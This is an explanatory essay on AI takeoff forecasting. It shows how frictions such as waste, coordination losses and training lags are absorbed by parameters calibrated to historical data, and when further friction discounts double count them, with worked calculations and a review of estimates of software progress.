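# Double counting frictions in AI takeoff models calibrated to historical data

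## Takeoff models, historical calibration and friction discounts

An AI takeoff model is a mathematical model of how quickly AI progress could accelerate once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. Modelers usually calibrate these models, which means choosing parameters that make the model reproduce past data. The historical pace of progress already reflects delays, because researchers queued for computers, duplicated each other's work and waited weeks or months for training runs to finish. A forecaster who calibrates to this history and then lowers the forecast to account for such delays may be counting them twice.

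In a hypothetical example, a laboratory doubles its software efficiency every year for ten years while its researchers lose a fifth of their working time waiting for experiments. An analyst fits a model to that decade, and the model predicts one doubling a year for a team of the same size. This rate already includes the effect of waiting. If progress is proportional to time worked, the same team would have managed 1.25 doublings a year without any waiting. But because the model has no explicit term for waiting, the analyst cuts the forecast by a fifth, counting the delay twice. The new forecast of 0.8 doublings a year would be right only if researchers lost 36% of their time. Over the next decade, the cut reduces the predicted improvement from 1,024-fold to 256-fold.

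Waiting is one example of a friction, which is anything that makes progress slower than the model's idealised mechanism would allow. Other examples are coordination costs, review and slow adoption. A friction discount is a reduction that an analyst applies to a model's parameter or output to allow for frictions. Double counting is discounting for a friction whose effect the calibrated parameter already includes. Whether the parameter includes a friction depends on the estimation window, which is the period and range of conditions used to estimate the parameter. If the laboratory's researchers will lose more of their time to waiting in the next decade than they did in the last, the analyst should apply a discount, but only for the increase.

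### The feedback loop

Forecasters define takeoff in several ways. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defined it as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that could automate all of them. Assuming such AI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave about a 10% chance that takeoff would last less than three months and about an 80% chance that it would last less than ten years, but warned that these numbers were not robust.

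More recent work concentrates on AI research itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which produces better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

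Better chips could contribute to the same feedback loop, but chip factories take years to build. Developers can use software improvements (algorithms, training methods, data) in further research almost immediately, so most of the modelling holds hardware fixed and tracks software efficiency, S, which is how much AI performance developers get from a given amount of computation. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. If AI progress keeps accelerating in this way without additional hardware, it is called a software intelligence explosion.

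### The law of motion

The usual starting point for these models, as Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out, is an equation from the economics of growth. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed it to repair a fault in the growth models of the time, which implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster. The record of the industrialised countries did not bear this out. Jones was writing about a whole economy, and the quantity that grew was total factor productivity, roughly the output that an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Other researchers later applied the equation to single technologies, among them computer hardware, crops and medicines. For software it reads:

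g = θ · S^(−β) · I^λ

The g on the left is the growth rate of software efficiency, meaning its proportional improvement per year. I is research input, which in the simplest case is the number of researchers.

The exponent λ measures parallel returns, or how strongly the pace of progress responds to more research input at one time. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains it by duplication. Twice as many researchers may make less than twice as many discoveries because some of them find the same things. Doubling the staff doubles the pace at λ = 1 but raises it by only 41% at λ = 0.5.

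The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as S grows. When β is above 0, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and at β = 1 every doubling of S halves the growth rate a team of fixed size can sustain. Evidence that β is above 0 comes from many industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year for decades. Jones observes that if difficulty had not risen, that growth rate would have increased 18-fold along with the research effort. Assuming λ = 1, Jones estimates β at about 0.2 from the chip record and about 3 from the record of the whole American economy.

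The remaining parameter is θ, the research productivity constant. Modellers usually set this scale factor so that the model matches the recent pace of progress.

λ and β pull against each other, and their ratio, r = λ/β, measures the returns to research. Suppose research input and software efficiency both grow at steady rates. Then g is constant, so the drag from rising difficulty must exactly cancel the push from growing input, which happens only if β times the growth rate of S equals λ times the growth rate of I. Software efficiency therefore grows r times as fast as research input. In doublings, r is the number of times S doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

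### Why r = 1 is the dividing line

So far the researchers are people, and I grows only as fast as companies can hire. The simplest way to close the loop appears in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. All research is automated, and research input equals the stock of compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Putting I = C · S into the law of motion gives

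g = θ · C^λ · S^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, S is the only variable on the right-hand side that changes. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. If λ is smaller than β, progress continues, but every gain lowers the growth rate. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. θ and C affect how long this takes, but not which of the three outcomes occurs. In this model, a discount on θ can therefore delay an explosion, while a discount on r can prevent it.

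Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a numerical example of the same race between a growing research workforce and ideas that get harder to find. It starts with one AI system that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two systems. In the fading case, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), but the workforce only doubles, so the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months. In the explosive case, each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so the first doubling takes 2 months, the second takes 1.5 months, and the infinite series of ever-shorter doublings takes eight months in total. The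 two cases correspond to an r of about 0.63 and 1.7.

Infinite progress in eight months is an artefact of the equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen, and treats the date at which the curve becomes vertical as a date before which something outside the model must take over. (Ord also uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. It passes 1 at the same point as λ/β does, but the two are otherwise not interchangeable.)

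More serious doubts concern the loop itself. Epoch AI warns that it treats thinking as the only input to research. If progress also depends on experiments, and software gains do not make those much cheaper to run, the simple loop overstates the case for an explosion. Tadepalli objects that an equation with a single research input implies that enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In Tadepalli's own model, an explosion requires two separate returns to exceed the threshold of 1, one for improvements in efficiency and one for growth in the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

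### Where the parameters come from

Whether a friction discount double counts depends on how the modeller obtained the parameter being discounted. Some parameters, such as Jones's β for computer chips, are estimated from historical data. That estimate is based on decades of research effort at firms such as Intel and Samsung, so the data already reflect any time those firms lost to abandoned designs or queues for equipment.

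The modeller infers other parameters by solving for the value that makes the model reproduce a known growth rate. θ is the standard example. Given recent figures for g, S and I, and values for the two exponents, only one value of θ fits. In the laboratory with the waiting researchers, θ comes out a fifth lower than it would have without the waiting, even though the equation has no term for waiting.

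Some parameters are assumptions, drawn from theory or the modeller's judgement. *GATE* (2025), an economy-wide model of AI automation on Epoch AI's website, lets users vary assumptions about frictions, technology and preferences. Whether an assumed parameter already includes frictions depends on what the person who chose it had in mind. If they were thinking of an ideal research process, a discount for ordinary delays may be appropriate.

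Historical frictions can enter a model unintentionally only through parameters that are estimated or backed out. In practice, a single parameter often comes partly from data and partly from assumptions. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, point out that the law of motion has three unknowns, so estimating them all requires growth rates and research inputs for at least three periods. For most kinds of software, only one average growth rate over many years is available, so they have to start from an assumed range for each parameter and use that one data point to narrow it. Jones's values for β likewise hold only if λ is 1. A smaller λ would mean a proportionally smaller β, which is a reason to trust estimates of r more than estimates of either exponent alone.

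Models calibrated to historical data already include the frictions that slowed past progress. Davidson, answering questions about takeoff modelling, noted that a model of this type matches plain trend extrapolation as long as research inputs keep growing at their historical rate, and forecasts faster progress only when inputs grow faster. Nobody who extends the trend line for chip density subtracts anything for abandoned designs, because the trend already reflects them. For the same reason, a calibrated model run on historical inputs needs no separate discount for the frictions in its data.

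### Two opposite errors

Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could hold back an intelligence explosion: diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time however skilled the researcher is, such as long training runs. Subtracting the first from r would count it twice, because β and λ already measure diminishing returns, in which Chan and colleagues include duplicated effort. They therefore assess diminishing returns through r and do not subtract them from it.

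The other three items are harder to classify, and they can lead to the opposite error, omission, which means leaving out a friction that is absent from the historical data or milder there. Training runs took months in the past too, so the data already include some of that delay. But human researchers could do every task in AI research, if imperfectly, and no historical series shows what happens when a huge automated workforce stalls on the few tasks it cannot do. Compute is the clearest example. Forethought calibrated its model on years when computing power was growing fast, then applied it to a scenario in which computing power stands still. Forethought acknowledges that this may lower r significantly. An analyst who refused every discount, on the grounds that history already includes frictions, would miss this effect.

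Both errors matter when r is close to 1, as it is in some current estimates. Tadepalli's central estimate for the efficiency condition is 1.07, and an explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. A 10% discount, whether or not it is justified, lowers that central estimate below the threshold of 1.

The effect on timing can be just as large. Suppose that r is estimated at 1.2 from historical data, that an analyst cuts it by a quarter to 0.9 to account for frictions, and that the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes one month. These values are illustrative and don't come from any published forecast. If λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

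| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| First ten doublings | about 6 months | about 14 months |
| Next ten doublings | about 2 months | about 31 months |

If a forecaster deducts a quarter for friction that the historical data already reflects, the forecast gives more than a year of warning, while the model used correctly gives half a year. But if the friction is real and new, leaving out the deduction leads the forecaster to predict an explosion when the model should show a slowdown.

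Double counting frictions looks more dangerous than omitting a discount that is due, because it makes the forecast takeoff too slow and could leave society too little time to prepare. Chan and colleagues argue that society may need years to build its defences, from new laws to physical protections, and so cannot wait for dangerous capabilities to appear before starting. Forethought adds that clear signs of an approaching explosion may also appear too late to act on. Omitting the discount is risky too, since the measures under discussion include limits on how fast companies may develop AI, and Chan and colleagues count delayed progress and the abuse of emergency powers among the risks of getting such measures wrong. A government may reasonably prepare for a faster takeoff than it expects, but it should make that margin an explicit part of its decision, so that others can see it and argue about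 its size. If a forecaster instead builds the margin into r by skipping a discount that is due, later analysts cannot tell how much of the estimate reflects caution and how much reflects evidence.

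## Which parameter absorbs a friction, and what discount remains

When a modeller fits the law of motion to historical data, θ, λ or β absorbs any friction in the data. Which parameter absorbs it depends on how the friction changes as research grows. Only frictions absorbed by λ or β lower r. The derivations and numbers below are original calculations from the law of motion, except where the text credits a source.

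### A constant share of wasted effort

Suppose a laboratory wastes a fixed share τ of its research effort, for example on queues for computers and on abandoned projects. Only (1 − τ) · I of its measured input does any good, so the law of motion becomes

g = F · S^(−β) · [(1 − τ) · I]^λ = [F · (1 − τ)^λ] · S^(−β) · I^λ

Here F is the research productivity constant that the laboratory would have without waste. The modeller cannot observe F, and fitting the equation to the laboratory's record yields only the product θ = F · (1 − τ)^λ. If λ is 0.6 and the laboratory wastes 30% of its effort, θ is 81% of F. The waste does not change the exponents λ and β or their ratio r.

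The same result appears when researchers estimate these parameters. In logarithms, the law of motion is log g = log θ − β · log S + λ · log I. Erdil and colleagues run regressions of this form, with log θ as the intercept and the exponents as slopes. Wasting a constant share of research input changes only the intercept. Such waste also doesn't affect the simplest estimate of r, which divides the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If a laboratory wastes 30% of its staff's time every year, its useful effort grows at the same rate as its headcount.

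Estimating r by dividing efficiency growth by input growth assumes steady growth. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues divided efficiency growth of 55% a year by input growth of 23% a year and got an r of about 2.4. A full statistical fit to the same data gave 0.825. Constant waste would bias neither estimate, but only the second is reasonable for chess.

### The incremental friction rule

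Let τ0 be the wasted share in the estimation window and τ1 the wasted share in the forecast period. The calibrated θ already contains the factor (1 − τ0)^λ, and the forecast needs (1 − τ1)^λ instead. The justified correction to the pace of progress is therefore

((1 − τ1) / (1 − τ0))^λ

An analyst who overlooks the calibration multiplies by (1 − τ1)^λ, which would be right only if the historical laboratory had wasted nothing. The table compares this factor with the correct one for λ = 0.6 and τ0 = 0.3.

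| Waste in the forecast period (τ1) | Justified factor | Naive factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 1.16 | 0.94 |
| None | 1.24 | 1.00 |

If waste stays at 30% of effort, no discount is needed, but the naive analyst still applies one of 19%. If waste rises to 50%, the correct discount is 18%, but the naive analyst applies 34%. In every row, the naive factor equals the correct factor multiplied by (1 − τ0)^λ, so the proportional error depends on past waste but not on future waste.

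The effect of a correction depends on the forecast. In the closed loop with fixed compute, a factor of 0.82 slows progress at every level of software efficiency, so each doubling takes 22% longer. If people still do the research and their number grows at a steady rate, the slowdown is temporary. Growth returns to its earlier rate because software efficiency has fallen behind its old path, which leaves easier improvements still to find. The level of software efficiency stays permanently lower, at ((1 − τ1) / (1 − τ0))^r times what it would have been. If r is 1.2 and waste rises from 30% (τ0) to 50% (τ1), that is a third lower.

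The window for τ0 may be shorter than the period the data cover. A modeller may estimate λ and β from decades of data but set θ to match the pace of the last year or two. τ0 is then the waste in that recent period, so figures for how laboratories worked a decade ago don't measure it.

### Frictions that automation removes

The factor is above 1 in the last two rows of the table. If automation removes a friction that slowed research in the estimation window, a model calibrated to that window will forecast too slow a pace, so the analyst should raise the forecast. With τ0 = 0.3 and λ = 0.6, eliminating all waste would raise the pace by 24%.

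Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and context, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work at once. But automation makes at least one friction worse for now. Copies of one AI system have highly correlated biases, so a large group of them may explore fewer ideas than the same number of people would. An analyst who counts only the new frictions, or only the vanished ones, can get both the sign and the size of the correction wrong.

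An upward correction can double count too. Forecasters often convert AI systems into an equivalent number of human researchers. If that number already reflects AI systems working around the clock without meetings or onboarding, those advantages are in I, and raising θ for them would count them twice.

### Why constant waste does not belong in r

A more serious mistake is to apply a constant friction to r. For example, if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2. If the laboratory wasted 30% of its effort in the past and will keep doing so, r needs no adjustment. Multiplying r by 0.7 gives 0.84, and multiplying it by the milder 0.81 gives 0.97, both of which are below the threshold of 1.

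No constant share of waste could turn acceleration into a slowdown. Suppose again that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. At these values, each later doubling takes 93% as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 15 months. If waste rose from 30% to 50%, the series would take about 18 months, but each doubling would still take 93% as long as the one before.

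Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same division between speed and acceleration with a different model. Burtsev defines a reproduction number, by analogy with epidemics, as the strength with which a gain in AI research ability raises later research productivity, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, small gains compound from one development cycle to the next. In the simple software loop, it equals λ/β. Baseline research productivity cancels out because it multiplies both the feedback and the rising difficulty.

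Burtsev's model also includes a loss that does move the threshold. Only some of the potential gain from better AI survives evaluation, integration, training and deployment to benefit the next system, and the surviving fraction multiplies the reproduction number directly. Constant waste leaves the threshold unchanged because it takes a fixed share of total effort, whereas this loss takes a fixed share of each proportional gain. If the surviving fraction is 0.8, research input grows in proportion to S^0.8 instead of S. A 1,000-fold rise in software efficiency then raises research input only 251-fold, which is three quarters less than in a lossless loop, and an r of 1.2 falls to an effective 0.96. An analyst who adds a "20% friction" to a model therefore needs to specify whether it is 20% of total effort or of each proportional gain.

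Waste that fell during the estimation window also affects r, but in the opposite direction. If a laboratory quadruples its headcount while the useful share of its effort rises from 50% to 70%, its useful effort rises 5.6-fold. A modeller who divides the growth in software efficiency by the growth in headcount will then overstate r by 24%. Jones lists declining misallocation (better use of people and resources) among the factors that together account for more than 80% of US economic growth since 1950. Erdil and colleagues point out that separating misallocation from the stock of ideas leaves less growth for ideas to explain, which lowers the estimate of r. A downward correction to r is justified here because waste cannot fall below zero, so its decline cannot raise growth indefinitely.

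### Waste that grows with the size of the effort

As a team grows, people know less about what the others are doing, so they duplicate more work and spend more of their time on coordination. Suppose the useful share of research effort I is proportional to I^(−δ). Useful effort is then proportional to I^(1−δ), and the fitted exponent is the underlying λ multiplied by (1 − δ). Since β does not change, r is also multiplied by (1 − δ).

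If each doubling of the research effort lowers the useful share by 10%, δ is about 0.15. An r that would have been 1.2 without this waste is then estimated from the data as 1.02. An analyst who subtracts something from that estimate for coordination losses is double counting, because the calibrated model already implies that the useful share will fall to about a third of its current level after ten more doublings of the workforce.

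A discount is needed only if waste rises faster with scale than it did in the estimation window. If δ changes from δ0 to δ1, both λ and r are multiplied by (1 − δ1) / (1 − δ0). For example, if the loss per doubling rises from 10% to 20%, r falls by a fifth, which is enough to take a calibrated value of 1.2 below 1.

This change also requires resetting θ. Suppose a modeller measures research input as 1,000 researchers and lowers λ from 0.6 to 0.48 for the forecast. Unless θ rises to compensate, the model's growth rate drops by more than half on the first day, before anything has happened. This drop depends only on the unit in which the modeller counts research input, and it acts as a second, accidental discount.

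How λ behaves at very large scales is disputed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a fast-growing population of AI researchers could take on the most easily divided tasks first, leaving work that is harder to divide for each further group. Trammell goes further and argues that there is a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at any given time. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find, install and test the improvements, probably over several rounds. Trammell believes that in the past a shortage of research effort usually limited progress more than this ceiling did. If so, the historical λ reflects little of the ceiling's effect, and the ceiling belongs among the frictions outside the historical range.

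### Drag that grows with the level of technology

Other frictions grow with the technology itself. A more capable system may need longer safety tests, and a change to a more complex codebase may need more review, even if the team stays the same size. Suppose the useful share of effort is proportional to S^(−γ). The law of motion raises useful effort to the power λ, so the fitted β is the underlying β plus λ · γ. This raises 1/r by γ, which lowers r. For example, if each doubling of software efficiency lowers the useful share of effort by 10%, an underlying r of 1.2 gives a fitted r of about 1.01.

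A friction calls for an adjustment only if it changes. If reviewers and testers will respond to better technology as they did in the past, β already includes their effect. If a new rule makes the testing burden rise more steeply with capability, the analyst should add the increase in γ to 1/r.

Waste that grows with the research effort and drag that grows with the technology have very similar effects in these examples. Historical data can rarely distinguish them, because research effort and technology rose together in most fields. Erdil and colleagues show that when both grow exponentially, the data determine r but not λ and β separately. In the American productivity data they examined, the two series have a correlation of 0.974, so for separating the exponents, 67 years of observations are equivalent to about three.

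Which exponent absorbed the frictions hardly matters for a forecast of r, since the estimate includes both frictions either way. It matters a great deal when research effort jumps before the technology has had time to advance. Suppose two models have the same r of 1.2, but λ is 0.6 in one and 0.7 in the other. If automation multiplies research input by 100 overnight, progress becomes 16 times faster in the first model and 25 times faster in the second. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work, and how much that size changes with better coordination tools.

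### A fixed lag

A lag is the time between an improvement and its use in further research. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) studies how education speeds the adoption of new techniques. In its first model, the technology in use is the best technology of some years earlier. If the best technology grows steadily at rate g and the lag is D, the technology in use grows at the same rate and stays at a constant fraction e^(−gD) of the best technology. Because this fraction is constant, θ absorbs the lag just as it absorbs constant waste.

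The fraction falls when growth speeds up. Suppose researchers work with tools that are a quarter of a year behind the frontier. If software efficiency triples each year (a growth rate of 1.1 in natural logarithms), their tools are at 76% of the frontier level. If the growth rate is eight times as high, the same delay leaves them at 11%. The incremental friction is therefore large even though the delay is unchanged.

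The rule for constant waste applies here if research input is proportional to the quality of the tools. The useful share was 0.76 in the estimation window and is 0.11 in the forecast, so with λ = 0.6 the correction is (0.11 / 0.76)^0.6, or about 0.32. But multiplying a forecast eightfold speed-up by 0.32 would overstate the slowdown, because the lag slows growth, and slower growth leaves the tools less far behind. The growth rate and the lag's effect are consistent at a speed-up of about 4.5, where the tools are at 29% of the frontier level. These figures also assume that research depended on such tools as heavily in the past as it will in the forecast. If people did most of the work in the estimation window, the lag slowed research less than these figures imply, and θ contains less of its effect.

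The average lag alone does not determine the discount. Nelson and Phelps considered their first model unrealistic because its delay did not depend on the gain from adopting new techniques. In their second model, users close a certain proportion of the remaining gap each year, and the gap widens as the frontier speeds up. With an average delay of a quarter of a year, this model puts the technology in use at 78% of the frontier in the slow case and 31% in the fast case, compared with 76% and 11% under the fixed lag. The two models would be nearly impossible to distinguish in historical data, but their forecasts for the fast case differ almost threefold.

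Burtsev's analysis shows that a lag changes how fast gains compound but not whether they do, so the dividing line stays at r = 1. However large the research effort, a gain cannot compound faster than the natural logarithm of the reproduction number, divided by the lag. In the simple loop with r = 1.2 and a lag of a quarter of a year, the growth rate of software efficiency still rises, but it cannot keep doubling more often than about once every 11 months, so it never becomes infinite.

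Developers may be able to shorten their lags, however. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, examines the most obvious lag, training time. Training a leading AI system takes about three months, and a new generation cannot contribute to research until its training ends. Davidson's median assumption is that software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. One extra doubling of efficiency lets developers train an equally capable system in half the time, provided they can spread the training over enough chips at once. If they must also halve training time each time the pace doubles, each doubling of pace takes six doublings of software instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

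Davidson also modelled a sudden transition, in which training runs still last 100 days when progress becomes ten times faster than today. Retraining then makes the explosion take about three times as long, roughly 16 months instead of 5. With 30-day runs, it takes about twice as long. Only part of this slowdown comes from delay, because the version with retraining also moves half of the compute from research to training. If a developer divided its compute in the same way during the estimation window, a calibrated θ already includes the slowdown from that split, and only the part due to delay would justify a discount. Davidson calls the note rough and its conclusions tentative, but it shows that the length of the lag when progress accelerates matters more than its historical average.

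### When the estimated relation itself shifts

Developers choose how long a training run lasts, and they will probably choose differently when progress is ten times faster. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, made a general argument about this kind of change, now called the Lucas critique. The equations in an economic model summarise decisions people made under particular conditions. When a government changes its policy, people decide differently and the old equations no longer hold, so a model that fits past data well may be useless for comparing new policies.

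One of Lucas's examples was a tax credit for businesses that buy equipment. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated how tax policy affects investment, assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end will hurry to buy while it lasts. Lucas calculated that a credit in force one year in six on average could have about 4.5 times the effect that the standard method implied.

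Lucas also described how forecasters kept their models accurate from quarter to quarter. When a model's recent predictions had been too high, they lowered its intercept by the average error. Resetting θ to match the latest pace of AI progress is similar, since log θ is the intercept of the law of motion. It includes current frictions in the forecast without anyone having to identify them. Lucas accepted that such methods forecast well over short periods, but denied that this success was evidence about what would happen under a different policy. By the same reasoning, if a takeoff model has tracked AI progress for several years, there is some reason to trust it for the next year of similar conditions, but much less for a period in which AI systems do all the research.

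Under the Lucas critique, frictions could shrink or grow after automation. Developers will have a strong incentive to shorten training runs and simplify reviews when each week of delay means more lost progress. But they may also let some kinds of waste grow. Companies try not to leave human researchers idle when they are expensive. If automated researchers are cheap and experimental compute is scarce, a company may sensibly let thousands of them wait for a free machine, and the wasted share of research labour will rise. Lucas's remedy was to estimate how the parameters depend on policy. For AI research, this would mean measuring τ and D in laboratories with different ratios of researchers to computers, and using the pattern to predict both values after automation.

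### Where the rule breaks down

The incremental friction rule treats each friction as if it acted alone. If a laboratory's team can prepare ten experiments a week, its computers can run eight and its reviewers can check seven, the laboratory completes seven. Making review instantaneous through automation raises output only to eight, because the computers become the bottleneck. An analyst who treated review as the only friction would predict ten. Frictions can also overlap, as when colleagues review code while its author waits for a machine. Adding separate discounts for waiting and review then counts the same hours twice, even if both frictions are new.

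The answer also depends on how the modeller measured research input. If I is the number of researchers, time spent in queues lowers θ. If I is the number of experiments completed, the queues have already lowered I, so they don't also lower θ. The chess data are an example, since they counted tests of the program. τ0 has to refer to the same unit as I. If I omits a factor altogether, such as experimental compute in a model that counts only researchers, that omission needs a separate correction from the one for waste.

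Even with a clear unit, τ0 is rarely known. Burtsev notes that existing evidence does not separately identify the strength of the feedback, the fraction of gains that survive or the rate at which research gets harder. Analysts can still use a range for τ0. If they expect half of all effort to be wasted in the forecast period and think the past figure was between 10% and 40%, then at λ = 0.6 the justified factor is between 0.70 and 0.90. If they have no reason to expect waste to change, the factor is 1 whatever τ0 was.

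The correction for constant waste also requires a value for λ. Raising waste from 30% to 50% gives a factor of 0.88 with the λ of 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues found for chess, and 0.71 if λ is 1. In the American productivity data, they could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no measurable effect on progress and that wasting half of it would make no difference. Few people believe this, but an analyst who rejects it is relying on judgement about how research works rather than on the calibration.

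## What estimates of software progress already contain

To apply the incremental friction rule, an analyst must know which frictions were present during the estimation window. Published estimates of software progress rarely list them, but an analyst can usually infer them from the researchers' measures of output and input, the years they covered and what they left out. The worked examples below are original calculations unless a source is cited.

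### How researchers measure a doubling time

Nobody can observe software efficiency directly, so researchers infer it from the training compute that AI models needed to reach a given level of performance. If a model from 2023 matches one from 2021 with a quarter of the compute, efficiency has doubled twice in two years. Comparing single models can produce very misleading estimates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of such estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Taken at face value, that is a 244-million-fold improvement per year.

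Fitting one equation to many models reduces this noise. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and their errors in predicting standard collections of text. They assumed that the error falls with the number of parameters N (the adjustable values inside a model) and the amount of training data D, and that both become more effective each year t:

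error = A · N^(−a) · e^(−p·t) + B · D^(−b) · e^(−q·t)

One year of progress lowers the first term as much as multiplying N by e^(p/a) would. The effectiveness of parameters therefore doubles every (a/p) · ln 2 years, and that of data every (b/q) · ln 2 years. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates add. With Ho and colleagues' central values, data effectiveness doubles about every 9 months and parameter effectiveness only about every 12 years. The combined doubling time is therefore also about 9 months. They refitted the equation to many resamples of their data and estimated a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central figure corresponds to a 2.7-fold improvement per year.

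The data support the combined rate much better than its two parts. Neither p nor q is statistically significant alone, and resamples that raise one tend to lower the other.

### What extending the trend assumes

The error in this equation depends only on the size of the model, the size of its data and the date. The rates p and q therefore reflect the frictions of a typical year in the window, along with that year's growth in researchers and chips. Extending the trend assumes that both the frictions and the growth continue.

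The law of motion shows how much the growth in inputs matters. Suppose β is 0.5 and efficiency is growing about 2.7-fold a year (a rate of 1 in natural logarithms). If research input stopped growing today, efficiency would rise ninefold over the next four years, whereas extrapolating the current trend gives a 55-fold rise. An analyst who expects input to stop growing should therefore adjust the extrapolated trend downward.

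Ho and colleagues counted only the compute that went into each finished model, so their data leave out the compute used in abandoned training runs. But abandoned runs delay the next good model, and the measured trend already includes this delay. Someone extending the trend should therefore not subtract anything for abandoned runs, though someone estimating the total cost of AI research should add them.

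Ho and colleagues also left out post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to reason at length before answering. Their estimate therefore excludes delays specific to post-training. They could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data, so their "algorithmic progress" includes both.

### Later estimates of the trend

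Most later estimates are higher, and all are very uncertain. The estimates Epoch AI collected for 2025 have central values between 3-fold and 20-fold a year, and one has an interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. Epoch AI's own best guess, which includes post-training, is about 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2-fold to 6-fold, taken from a 2024 study.

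On a log scale, the bottom of Epoch AI's range is less than a fifth of the top, so the choice of estimate can matter far more than a friction discount of 10% or 20%. Tadepalli also found that the estimate of efficiency progress matters a lot in a model of the software feedback loop. The 95% interval for the returns to efficiency research runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and learning the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

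Part of the disagreement comes from differences between developers. The 2024 equation treats all developers as having equally good software at any given time. Epoch AI reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that, because of this, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) addresses this by estimating a separate efficiency level for each major developer. It uses scores from 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Between early 2023 and late 2024, progress shared across the field reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Over the same period, the training compute of the best-performing model rose about 5,000-fold.

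Mertens and colleagues also found large differences within companies. After they accounted for compute and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as models at the 10th percentile. Some of the inefficient models may result from mistakes, but others are probably specialised for tasks the test did not cover. The data contain only released models, so they cannot show how much effort developers wasted.

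### Gains that depend on scale

The 2024 trend implies that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient by 2023, although Ho and colleagues saw no gain that large in their data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by removing the period's main innovations one at a time from a small modern model. Together, the innovations they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold. Adding published estimates for the ones they could not test still gave a total of less than 100-fold.

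Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes to compare the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated this pattern to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against training data, both of which help more as compute increases.

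An old invention can therefore look like continuing progress. Suppose the advantage of a new design is proportional to training compute raised to the power 0.35. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so measured efficiency would rise by 64% a year even if nobody invented anything else. Gundlach and colleagues found a rate of 63% a year when they compared modern transformers with the LSTM, and zero when they compared the same models with an ordinary transformer.

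This evidence is suggestive but not strong. The experiments used small models, and the extrapolation to 2023 covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs. Epoch AI also points out that models kept improving in a recent year when training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

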